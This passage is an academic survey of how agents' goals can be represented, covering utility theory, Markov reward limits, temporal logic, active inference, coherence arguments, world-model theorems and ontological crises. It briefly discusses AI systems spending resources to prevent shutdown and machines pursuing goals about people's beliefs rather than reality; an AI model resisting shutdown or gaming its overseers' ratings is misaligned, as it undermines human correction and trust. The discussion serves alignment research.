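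An agent that knows the outcome of each action needs only a ranking of outcomes to choose between them, not the numbers in a utility function. But suppose the game character can stay on a safe platform or try a jump that ends either at the coin or in a pit. It prefers the coin to the platform and the platform to the pit. With only this ranking, it can't judge whether the chance of the coin is worth the risk of the pit. The wiki page *Values* makes this point with a similar example.

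John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when suitable numbers exist. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. L ≽ M means that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L (or both, if the agent is indifferent).
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
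- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω) u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) u(ω)

where the sums run over the outcomes ω. The agent then chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. We can multiply u by any positive number, or add a constant to it, without changing any choice. Apart from that, the preferences fix u completely.

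Continuity lets us measure u. We set the utility of the pit to 0 and the coin to 1, then find the chance of success at which the agent is indifferent between jumping and staying. If this is 70%, the platform has a utility of 0.7. A scale with the pit at 20, the platform at 90 and the coin at 120 would represent the same preferences. A utility of 90 therefore means nothing by itself, which is why Abel and Ho count the numbers as part of a goal's form and the preferences as its meaning.

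A utility function can express any preferences that satisfy the axioms. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* notes that expected utility can describe any behaviour at all if the outcomes are complete histories of what the agent saw and did. A utility function over histories also does nothing to reduce the computation needed. Even if the game had only two buttons, a level of 1,000 steps would allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) sequences of presses, and the definition would give the agent no way to avoid scoring each one.

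### Markov reward

Most work in reinforcement learning uses a more restricted form, the Markov reward function, which gives each step a number that depends only on the current state and action. The agent's goal is to maximize the expected total, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The 10 points for the coin are a reward of this kind. Here we treat reward as a way to write a goal, not as a training signal.

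The restriction makes planning much easier. The best total that an agent can expect from a state s satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The agent needs one number for each state, and it can calculate these numbers from one another without listing whole histories. Computer scientists call this dynamic programming.

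Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising expected total reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested this by asking whether a designer can always find a Markov reward function for a task. One of their definitions of a task is a set of acceptable policies, all of which must score higher than every other policy.

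A small example shows that this is sometimes impossible. There are two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, a and b. The policy ab takes a in state 1 and b in state 2, and aa, ba and bb are defined likewise. The task is to act differently in the two states, so only ab and ba are acceptable.

Suppose that the actions have no effect on which state comes next. Every policy then spends the same discounted amount of time in state 1, which we can call ρ₁, and the same amount in state 2, which we can call ρ₂. The value of a policy that takes x in state 1 and y in state 2 is

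V(xy) = ρ₁ · r(1, x) + ρ₂ · r(2, y)

If we add up the values of the acceptable policies, each of the four possible rewards appears exactly once. The same is true of the unacceptable policies, so

V(ab) + V(ba) = V(aa) + V(bb)

If ab and ba both scored higher than aa and bb, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward function can express this task.

The problem remains when actions do affect transitions. An agent can improve any policy that isn't optimal by changing its action in just one state. If it starts from an acceptable policy and keeps doing this, it eventually reaches an optimal policy, and every policy on the way must also be acceptable because it scores higher than the one before. So any acceptable policy must be reachable from any other by changing one state's action at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. That is impossible here because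 ab and ba differ in both states. Likewise, no Markov reward function expresses "choose a direction and always move that way" on a grid, because the four acceptable policies differ in every square.

Abel and colleagues also found such tasks by random sampling. In each of several settings, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually in an environment with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These environments are very small, and random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks people care about. An efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward function whenever one exists and detect when none does.

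They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single function that works in both. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to express the task as a reward function.

The designer can get around this limit in two ways. If the state includes the agent's last action, the designer can give a point whenever the agent takes a different action in the other state. The designer can also use several Markov rewards together, which Miura proves can specify any set of deterministic policies in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023). In our example, one reward could count uses of a and another could count uses of b, and a policy would be acceptable if both totals were above zero.

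### When a Markov reward is enough

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can represent a goal. A goal here is a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories. One policy is better than another if, for every history length from some point onwards, the agent prefers the distribution that the first policy produces.

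If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a reward function can always represent them. The reward after each step is the amount by which that step changed the utility of the history so far, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But the reward may depend on everything that has happened, so it may not be Markov, and an agent with limited memory might be unable to calculate it.

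A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the history A with an extra step t placed in front. In terms of utility, the axiom is that every step t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [ u(A) − u(B) ]

In other words, beginning with t may shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse it. Now let B be the empty history, which has a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t on its own. The equation becomes

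u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A)

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they can be represented by a Markov reward, where the total value is the reward for the present step plus a discounted value for the rest.

The goal of acting differently in the two states violates the fifth axiom. An agent that takes action *a* in state 1 should prefer *b* in state 2, and an agent that takes *b* first should prefer *a*. The first action therefore reverses the preference between the futures, which no discount can do.

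Some more practical goals also break the axioms. Suppose a taxi should carry as many passengers as possible while causing no more than one expected scratch a day. Driving fast carries 10 passengers and causes 1.5 scratches. Driving slowly carries 6 and causes 0.5, so it is better because only it meets the limit. Now suppose that under either plan there is a 50% chance that the taxi stays in the garage. The fast plan then causes only 0.75 expected scratches, which is within the limit, and carries 5 expected passengers, while the slow plan carries 3. The fast plan is now better, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that limits on expected totals can break continuity as well.

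Dislike of risk can make an agent's best action depend on the past, as in the task of acting differently. For example, an agent might first receive 0 or 1 by chance and then choose to receive 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in the total enough, it will choose whichever number it did not get before, so that the total is always 1. Adding the first payment to the state solves the problem here too.

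Goals like these can still be rational, and Markov rewards can still be useful. A designer can often make a Markov reward work for such a goal by including more of the past in the state. But each addition makes the state larger, which reduces the computational advantage that made Markov rewards attractive.

### Formulas and programs

A goal can also be a condition that is true or false. In classical planning, the condition applies to a single state, as in "the character is touching the coin". Temporal logic adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", so a formula can describe a course of events: eventually touch the coin, never touch an enemy, and do not take the coin until you have taken the gem.

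The agent can keep track of such a formula with a small automaton. For "take the gem, then the coin", the automaton starts in one state, moves to a second when the character takes the gem, and gives a reward if the character takes the coin after that. Researchers call an automaton of this kind a reward machine. The reward depends on the past, but only through the automaton's state. If the agent treats the game state and the automaton's state as a single larger state, it can use dynamic programming again, though this example then has twice as many states.

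Abel and Ho rate temporal logic as more expressive than Markov reward, and it can express "a in state 1 and b in state 2, or b in state 1 and a in state 2". We can also combine formulas with "and", "or" and "not". Under some assumptions, the same operations work on ordinary reward functions. The rat needed to combine goals in this way. But a formula that is only true or false doesn't specify how much of one goal to give up for another. An agent that can't be certain of both reaching the coin and avoiding the enemies needs another rule to decide how much danger to accept.

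Davidson and colleagues propose that human goals resemble programs that produce rewards. Such a program takes in what happens and returns a score, such as one point for every coin that the character collects without having touched the ground since the last one. It can store information, count, and reuse parts of other goals, which makes it flexible. What the agent can compute depends on the program. A short program with a small memory can work like a reward machine, but with an arbitrary program the agent may have no better method than to imagine many histories and run the program on each.

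### A distribution over desired observations

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats a goal as a kind of prediction. The agent has a goal distribution g, which gives high probability to the observations it wants. The surprise of an observation x is −log g(x), so undesired observations are surprising. Levine gives the example of a creature whose distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C, so it finds cold surprising and puts on a coat.

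The agent chooses a policy π with a low expected free energy:

F(π) = Σ E[ −log g(xₜ) ] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ)

The first sum is the surprise the agent expects, measured against its goal. In the second sum, I(zₜ; xₜ) is how much the agent expects its observation xₜ to reveal about the hidden state zₜ.

Suppose g gives probability 0.9 to a final screen with the character at the coin and 0.1 to any other ending. With natural logarithms, reaching the coin has a surprise of about 0.11 and missing it has a surprise of about 2.30. The expected surprise is 0.54 for a policy that succeeds 80% of the time and 1.20 for one that succeeds half the time. If only the first sum counted, the agent would choose the more successful policy.

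So would a utility maximiser. If we set the utility of a course of events τ to

u(τ) = Σ log g(xₜ)

then minimising the first sum is the same as maximising expected utility. The translation also works in the other direction. Given any bounded utility on observations, we can raise e to the power of each utility and rescale the results so that they add up to 1, which gives a goal distribution with the same preferences. So utility functions and goal distributions are different forms that can have the same meaning.

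The information term can change what the agent does. Suppose the coin is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the agent can either wait or read a sign that shows where it is. If g makes both views equally desirable, reading the sign has the lower score by ln 2, or about 0.69, so the active-inference agent would read it even if the level were about to end. A utility maximiser would have a reason to read it only if it could use the information later. Levine describes this direct preference for information as a substitute for planning that takes less computation, because the agent looks only one step ahead instead of working out how the information will eventually be useful. Active inference also saves computation by keeping the agent's beliefs within a simple family of distributions instead of calculating exact probabilities.

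A well-known objection is that a creature that tries to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. This would be right if the creature measured surprise against its own predictions, since it can predict a dark room very well. The usual reply is that it measures surprise against its goal distribution, g. If g includes being well fed, the creature finds hunger surprising, however confidently it predicts hunger. The information term also gives it a reason to leave while there is something to learn outside.

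I think this reply succeeds, but g plays the same role in it that a utility function plays elsewhere. Active inference shows how an agent could represent its goal as a prediction, but this doesn't imply that an agent that only makes predictions will acquire a goal.

The utility that a goal distribution expresses is a sum over time, so it has much the same limits as a Markov reward. It also depends only on observations, so an agent whose goal is to see a coin would be satisfied by a convincing picture of one. The page *Values* calls this an impoverished kind of value. To want the coin itself, the agent needs a goal stated in the concepts of its world-model, and such a goal can fail if those concepts fail.

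### Rewards that differ but mean the same

Two goals written as different Markov rewards can still have the same optimal policy. The standard example is reward shaping, in which a designer adds intermediate rewards to help an agent learn. In CoinRun, a designer might give the network points for getting closer to the coin.

If the designer gives one point for every step towards the coin and subtracts nothing for steps away, the best policy may change completely. The character would earn about 500 points by running back and forth for 1,000 steps, but only 10 for getting the coin.

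The solution is to charge for moving away as much as the agent earned for moving closer. More generally, the designer chooses a function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole level, nearly all the extra rewards cancel, because the agent gains each state's potential on arriving and loses the same discounted amount on leaving. If the potential is zero once the level is over, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This total is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping rewards must have this form to guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

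Abel and Ho apply the result to a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and motivates herself by trying to beat the previous day's time. If she only enjoys improving, her best strategy is to keep getting slower and then faster again forever, so she also has to dislike getting slower.

The two forms may still differ in how well an agent learns from them, because shaping gives it something to learn from at every step. They could also mislead a researcher who found a signal inside a game-playing network that rose whenever the character approached the coin. The signal might express a goal of repeatedly approaching the coin or a shaped version of the goal of reaching it. The researcher would need to know whether the signal fell when the character retreated, and how the network added up the signal's values over time, to tell which goal it expressed.

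### Whether capable agents must have a utility function

Some alignment researchers have argued that capable agents must represent their goals as a utility function, or at least behave as if they did. They reason that an agent whose preferences don't fit a utility function will sometimes choose a course of action that is worse, by its own standards, than another it could have taken. They conclude that sufficiently advanced agents, which won't make such mistakes, will behave like maximisers of expected utility.

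The usual illustration is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it has A, it will pay a penny to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then has A again and is three pence poorer. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) develops such arguments for all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. In each, an agent that violates the axiom ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices it would face. Levine adds that competition may remove agents that others can exploit in this way.

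In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) objects that no theorem supports the first step of the argument. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows which preferences a utility function can represent, but it doesn't involve exploitation. The Dutch book arguments are about exploitation, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem connects expected utility with avoiding inferior policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

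Thornley concentrates on completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two things in two ways. If it is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one will make it prefer that pot. But if it has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, it may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No single utility function can represent one, because if the egg and the album had unequal utilities, the agent would already prefer one of them, and if they had equal utilities, the extra dollar would make it prefer the egg.

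In a money pump for completeness, this agent first chooses between taking the egg with a dollar and moving on to a second choice, between the album and the egg alone. The agent doesn't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album, so it may move on. It also doesn't prefer the album to the egg, so it may then take the egg alone, which leaves it a dollar worse off than if it had taken the first option.

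But the agent's preferences don't require it to do this. Thornley suggests that it could follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After turning down the egg with a dollar, it would take the album. He argues that this policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against its preferences. He assumes that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent goes on to a second choice only if something there is not worse than what it turned down, so it always has an acceptable option left. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to this agent either.

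Bradley reaches a similar conclusion in *Pick the sugar*, using a choice between incomparable holidays to argue that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still be rational over a sequence of choices.

John Wentworth, who had once defended incomplete preferences, argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with such preferences can do better, by its own original standards, if it commits to more complete ones. Suppose it has an egg, and somebody will offer it an album for the egg and then the egg plus a dollar for the album. If it accepts only swaps it strictly prefers, it will refuse the album and miss the dollar, which it would get by committing to accept the album.

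This is a good argument against judging each swap on its own. But an agent that looks ahead can plan to accept both swaps without forming any preference between the egg and the album. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a rule for choosing over time and derives conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

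It is harder to say how much of the incompleteness would remain visible in the agent's behaviour. Once Thornley's agent has turned down the egg plus a dollar, it will always take the album over the egg, just as if it preferred the album. If enough of its choices depend on earlier ones in this way, its behaviour might become hard to distinguish from that of an agent with complete preferences. This matters because one proposal for keeping AI systems under control is to give them a preferential gap about when they are shut down, so that they won't spend resources to prevent shutdown. Petersen's conditions are partly an attempt to ensure that such an agent stays willing to shut down as time passes.

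Incomplete preferences also cause problems when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent likes fruit but has no rate of exchange between apples and oranges. It can have one apple and one orange for certain, or it can toss a coin and get either three apples or three oranges. The coin toss gives it one and a half of each on average, so under the usual theories of incomplete preferences it should choose to toss. Yet the agent prefers neither three apples nor three oranges to one of each. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) generalises this conflict: when enough outcomes are incomparable, an agent that satisfies independence must sometimes prefer a lottery even though it prefers none of that lottery's outcomes to the alternative's.

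Doody raises another difficulty in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*. It seems reasonable not to disprefer an option that never turns out worse than the alternative. Doody argues that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences that respects this principle will violate transitivity. Thornley's defence assumes transitive strict preferences, so an agent relying on it might have to give up the principle. These difficulties show that incomplete preferences can't simply be added to an otherwise standard theory, though they don't show that such preferences are open to exploitation.

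Training may push an AI system towards complete preferences, whether or not incomplete ones would have made it less capable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers usually collect data on human preferences by making people choose between two alternatives, without letting them answer that they can't compare the two. Reward functions have the same limitation. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that a designer who writes every goal as a reward excludes goals that involve incomparable things.

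Capable agents may also have good reason not to maximise expected utility, because maximising it exactly can take more computation than the improved choices are worth. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) uses a similar argument from the philosopher Adam Bales to question whether advanced systems would do so. For example, an agent may do better to lose a dollar occasionally than to spend an hour making sure it never does.

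Even a successful exploitation argument would show only that a capable agent behaves as if it had a utility function. This concerns the meaning of the agent's goals, not their form. An agent could store its goal as a temporal formula, a program or a goal distribution and still make the choices that maximize a utility function, just as the same path to the coin is optimal under both the shaped reward and the original.

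## The world-model in which goals are stated

An agent can compare its goal only with its observations and what it infers from them, so a goal about anything other than those observations has to use the concepts of its world-model. If the game agent's goal is to touch the coin, some part of its world-model must represent the coin. The agent then chooses actions that, according to the model, lead to the character touching the coin.

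These concepts may be too coarse. An agent with a single concept for small yellow things can't want coins rather than lemons. They may also be wrong, like the map that sends Levine's drone into traffic. Ruthenis points out in *Value Formation* that a planner searches the world-model rather than the world, so an inaccurate model reduces the agent's control over real events however well it plans. The concepts may also change as the agent learns, and *Values* warns that they sometimes change so much that there is no sensible way to restate the old goal. Some goals, such as people's goal of avoiding pain, concern the agent itself, and an agent with such a goal needs a model that includes its own internal states.

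According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use the term "world-model" for models that predict how an environment changes, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. Here it still means the agent's own account of how the world works, which may leave a great deal out.

It isn't obvious that a capable agent needs a world-model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to it without any internal representation. People who disagree often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. But the theorem shows only that a best controller can respond to each state in a fixed way, and a controller that always did the same thing would meet that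 condition. Two recent theorems better support the claim that a capable agent needs a world-model.

### Adapting to a changed environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt consider an agent that makes a single decision in an environment that an experimenter can alter. The experimenter knows the agent's utility function and which variables the environment contains, but not how probable their values are or which variables cause which. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent chooses optimally after every alteration in a large class, the experimenter can use its choices to reconstruct the causal model of all the variables that affect its utility.

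Suppose that a doctor wants to cure as many patients as possible. Treatment A cures a patient with probability 0.8 if a hidden factor is present and 0.2 if it is absent. Treatment B cures with probability 0.5 either way. If the factor is present with probability P, the chance that A works is

0.8P + 0.2(1 − P) = 0.2 + 0.6P

This equals 0.5 when P = 0.5, so an optimal doctor chooses B below that point and A above it.

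The experimenter wants to know the probability p that an ordinary patient has the factor, according to the doctor's model. If the doctor gives ordinary patients B, this shows only that p is at most 0.5. But the experimenter can mix ordinary patients with patients who certainly have the factor, tell the doctor the proportions, and vary them. When a share q of the group is ordinary, the probability of the factor in the whole group is

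qp + (1 − q)

The doctor chooses A when there are few ordinary patients and switches to B as q rises. At the switch, the expression equals 0.5. If the switch comes at q = 0.714, then p = 1 − 0.5/0.714, or about 0.3. The switch gives one equation about the doctor's model, which is enough here because p is the only unknown.

More switch points reveal causes. Suppose that a gene and the factor tend to occur together, which could happen if the gene caused the factor or if the factor somehow caused the gene. The experimenter imagines a ward where every patient has received the gene, finds the switch point there, and calculates that the factor has a probability of 0.6. On a ward where nobody has the gene, the probability is 0.2. Because these differ, the gene influences the factor in the doctor's model. The factor's probability among ordinary patients is 0.3, so a quarter of them must have the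 gene, since 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3. The general proof works backwards in this way, from the immediate causes of the utility to the causes of those causes.

The result also holds approximately for imperfect agents. Suppose the doctor accepts any treatment whose chance of success is within 0.03 of the best. The switch may then come anywhere between P = 0.45 and P = 0.55, and from a switch at q = 0.714 we can infer only that p is between about 0.23 and 0.37. Doubling the doctor's tolerance doubles this range. In general, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the agent's regret (the expected utility it loses by not choosing optimally), as long as the regret is small. Weak causal links may be missing from the reconstruction.

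Richens and Everitt also show that a good causal model is enough for an agent to choose well after such changes, whatever its utility function over the same variables. So a model the agent learned while pursuing one goal would work equally well for another. This is one way an agent might stay competent in a new situation while pursuing something its designers didn't intend.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with every mixture of "local" changes, meaning changes to a variable that do not depend on the values of the others. There must be no single choice that is best in every environment, because an agent that always made that choice would do well without knowing anything. The agent's decision must also not affect the variables that its utility depends on. Many prediction tasks meet this condition, but CoinRun does not, because every jump changes what happens next.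 Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this restriction. The theorem also holds only for almost all environments, though the exceptions require exact numerical coincidences, such as a variable that affects how much the results vary but never their average.

### Pursuing many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goal. The agent observes the whole state of its environment and takes as input a goal written in temporal logic. A goal can be a sequence of n sub-goals, where n is the goal's depth. It can also combine two sequences, so that the agent succeeds if it completes either one. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

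The proof makes the agent bet on its own environment. Suppose that a jump from a certain ledge reaches a platform with probability 0.7. The experimenter gives the agent two ways to succeed:

- press left, then make ten jumps from the ledge, of which at most k reach the platform
- press right, then make ten jumps from the ledge, of which more than k reach the platform

The agent can't influence how the jumps turn out, so it can only pick the likelier alternative, and its first button press shows which one it picked. When k is 6, the probability of more than six successes is 0.65, so a perfect agent presses right. When k is 7, the probability of at most seven successes is 0.62, so it presses left. The switch at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7. The experimenter can recover the whole transition part of the world-model by repeating this for every state, action and result.

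If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

A goal of ten jumps has a depth of 21, because each jump needs two sub-goals (one for returning to the ledge and jumping, one for the result) and the first button press adds one more. For a perfect agent, the bound on the error for our jump is about 0.14 at that depth and about 0.05 at depth 201, which takes 100 jumps. At depth 201, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent has the same bound as a perfect agent at depth 21. Long goals therefore reveal a good deal about an agent's model even if the agent usually fails.

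The bound is much weaker for rare events. If the jump has a 1% chance of triggering a trap, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 201 is also about 1%, so the agent might treat the trap as impossible. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that care only about the result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities, because it needs to know only which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

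They tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked because their average performance was good. The agents had explicit world-models, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour, but not that an agent without an explicit model would have to acquire one.

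The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and unchanging rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A level of CoinRun violates the last assumption because the character can't come back from death. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed and random settings, and shows that even agents less general than the original theorem required contain enough information to compute a model.

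An agent that can pursue new goals may still know less than one that can adapt to new environments. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer always come on in the same time step. To plan in this environment, the agent needs to know what each action does to the pair, but not which one triggers the other. It would need to know that if somebody disconnected one of them. This is why the 2024 theorem, which covers adapting to new environments, recovers causes within a time step and the 2025 theorem does not.

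### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem shows that the CoinRun network has a world-model. The 2025 theorem doesn't apply because the network takes no goals as input. The 2024 theorem requires an agent that adapts well, and whether this one does depends on its goal. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the network ran past it, which was a failure to adapt if its goal was to get the coin but a success if its goal was to reach the end of the level.

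Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world-model. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world-model. Richens and colleagues infer a world-model from a policy and a goal. Each method requires two of the three to find the other, but an observer of an unfamiliar system has only its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this behaviour is consistent with many goals.

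The theorems also don't show how the agent stores its model. A look-up table that listed the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy the 2025 theorem, because an experimenter could extract the transition probabilities from its entries. Nothing in the table would need to stand for a ledge or a jump, and the agent would not have to predict anything. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Their conclusion that there is "no model-free path" to general agents is therefore weaker than it sounds. It doesn't refute Brooks's claim that agents don't need internal representations, because a policy can carry information about the world without containing a representation of it.

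Looking inside a network can give better evidence that it stores a model. Richens and Everitt discuss an experiment on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. This evidence is mechanistic, but it comes from only one network and one game.

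The theorems recover how the environment works, but an agent plans with its own beliefs, which may be false. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure can recover those beliefs if we assume that the agent does well according to its own model. The procedure still describes the beliefs in terms of the states that the experimenter used to write the goals, so if the agent divides the world up differently, we won't learn the concepts in which its own goals are written.

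### The pointers problem

The doctor's hidden factor is a latent variable, which means that it is part of the doctor's model but has to be inferred rather than observed. Most of what people want concerns latent variables. For example, a mother wants her son abroad to be happy. She observes only his letters and phone calls, but she wouldn't trade his happiness for a lifetime of cheerful forged letters. Her goal is about something in her model of the world, not about her observations.

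John Wentworth calls the resulting difficulty the pointers problem. Suppose the mother asks a machine to look after her son's happiness. The machine has its own world-model, so it can adopt her goal only if something determines which variable, or combination of variables, in that model corresponds to "happy" in hers. The model may contain no match, or it may contain several candidates that have always occurred together, such as his being happy, his saying so, and her believing it.

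She can't solve the problem just by rating outcomes, because her ratings depend on what she believes about the outcomes. She would rate the forged letters highly as long as she believed they were real. A machine that learned to bring about whatever she rates highly would acquire a goal about her beliefs. The developers of the coin agent had a small version of this problem, since their reward was as consistent with reaching the end of the level as with getting the coin.

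The problem would be easier if different agents tended to form the same concepts. Alignment researchers call a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises the world so usefully that many kinds of agent would arrive at it. "Coin" and "person" are plausible examples. "Happy" is a less certain one, and even people disagree about what it means.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

The same problem can arise within a single agent when it replaces its world-model. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He imagines an agent that understands classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a model based on quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It can't plan until it knows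 which states of the new model count as the right temperature.

A designer could avoid this problem by defining the goal over the agent's observations, since the agent's sensors stay the same when its theories change. But de Blanc wants the goal to concern the environment itself, so he looks for a systematic way to translate a utility function from an old model to a new one.

His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each state s of the new model, it finds a probability φ(o | s) for each state o of the old one, which expresses how well the two match. The new utility of s is then the average of the old utilities:

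U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U_old(o)

To find φ, the method also constructs a second map, from the old model to the new. With both maps, we can predict the result of an action in the new model either directly or by translating the present state into the old model, making the prediction there, and translating the result back. The method chooses the maps that bring these two predictions as close together as possible for every action. It does the same for predictions in the old model, and it also makes the two models agree about what the agent will observe. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

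De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. The agent can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It matched the second and fourth locations to the old second and third, and split the middle location almost equally between those two. The right end therefore has a utility of 1 and everywhere else has 0, which is what most people would expect. If the old utilities had been 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, the new ones would have been 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

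De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It takes too much computation for large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. Even on the corridor, the program reached different answers from different starting points.

A more basic problem is that the method matches states by what they predict, which may not be what made them desirable. Suppose the old model had one state for holding a coin, and the new model has separate states for holding a real gold coin and holding a perfect fake. If both states lead to the same observations and respond to actions in the same way, the method gives them the same utility. This might be right for an agent that wanted something shiny, but not for one that wanted gold. We can't determine which the agent wanted from the old utility function, because the old model used the same state for both coins.

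The method can also hide a complete failure of the old concepts. Suppose the agent stood at the right end of the corridor because it believed this pleased a spirit who lived there, and its new model has the same corridor but no spirit. The two models have the same structure, and de Blanc requires the translation to depend only on structure, not on what the states are called. So the method translates "at the right end, with the spirit pleased" into "at the right end", and the agent keeps standing there even though its new model contains no spirit to please.

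### Concepts that gain detail and concepts that refer to nothing

In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis distinguishes an ontology expansion, in which the agent learns that something it cares about consists of parts, from an ontology break, in which it learns that the thing doesn't exist. He regards them as the ends of a continuum, with most real cases in between.

Learning that people consist of cells is an expansion. Somebody who wanted her friends to be happy can still want this, because "friend" and "happy" still refer to something real, which she now knows depends on the states of many smaller things. She can think about the cells when it helps, for instance if a friend is ill, but she needn't care how they are arranged as long as the friend is well. The temperature of a room similarly survives the move to quantum physics, since physicists can define temperature there too. De Blanc's agent would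 have to learn the new definition, but it could then keep its goal.

This works only if the old concept still has a clear meaning in the more detailed model, and extra detail often brings new borderline cases. Suppose the game agent wants to take the coin, then learns that the coin is made of a hundred separable grains. Taking all of them presumably counts as taking the coin, and taking none doesn't. But the old goal doesn't settle how much fifty grains are worth, or whether a guaranteed fifty are better than an even chance of getting all hundred. Whoever repairs the goal has to add something to it. Ruthenis also allows that another of the agent's values may respond to the new detail, as when a person finds some arrangements of gut bacteria beautiful and so might care about them after all.

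A break occurs when, for example, a woman who has organised her life around serving God comes to believe that there is no God. Nothing in her new model corresponds to what she valued, so she cannot translate the value into it. Ruthenis's solution is for her to go back to the narrower goals from which she formed the value. She might remember that serving God gave her a higher purpose and a sense of belonging to a community. Neither requires God to exist, so she can look for other ways to achieve them in the world as she now understands it.

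This repair can also fail, because the narrower goals may themselves refer to things that don't exist. Ruthenis thinks the agent may then have to suppress or ignore them. He thinks it unlikely that all of an agent's original goals would fail this way, because many probably concern its own mental actions, whose existence it can hardly doubt. But if the lost concept was central to the world-model, the agent may have to rebuild most of its values, and they may end up very different. An agent may also protect a value by refusing to give up the belief behind it, like a spiritualist who won't consider that there are no spirits. It then keeps its goal but has a worse model, which gives it less control over everything else it wants.

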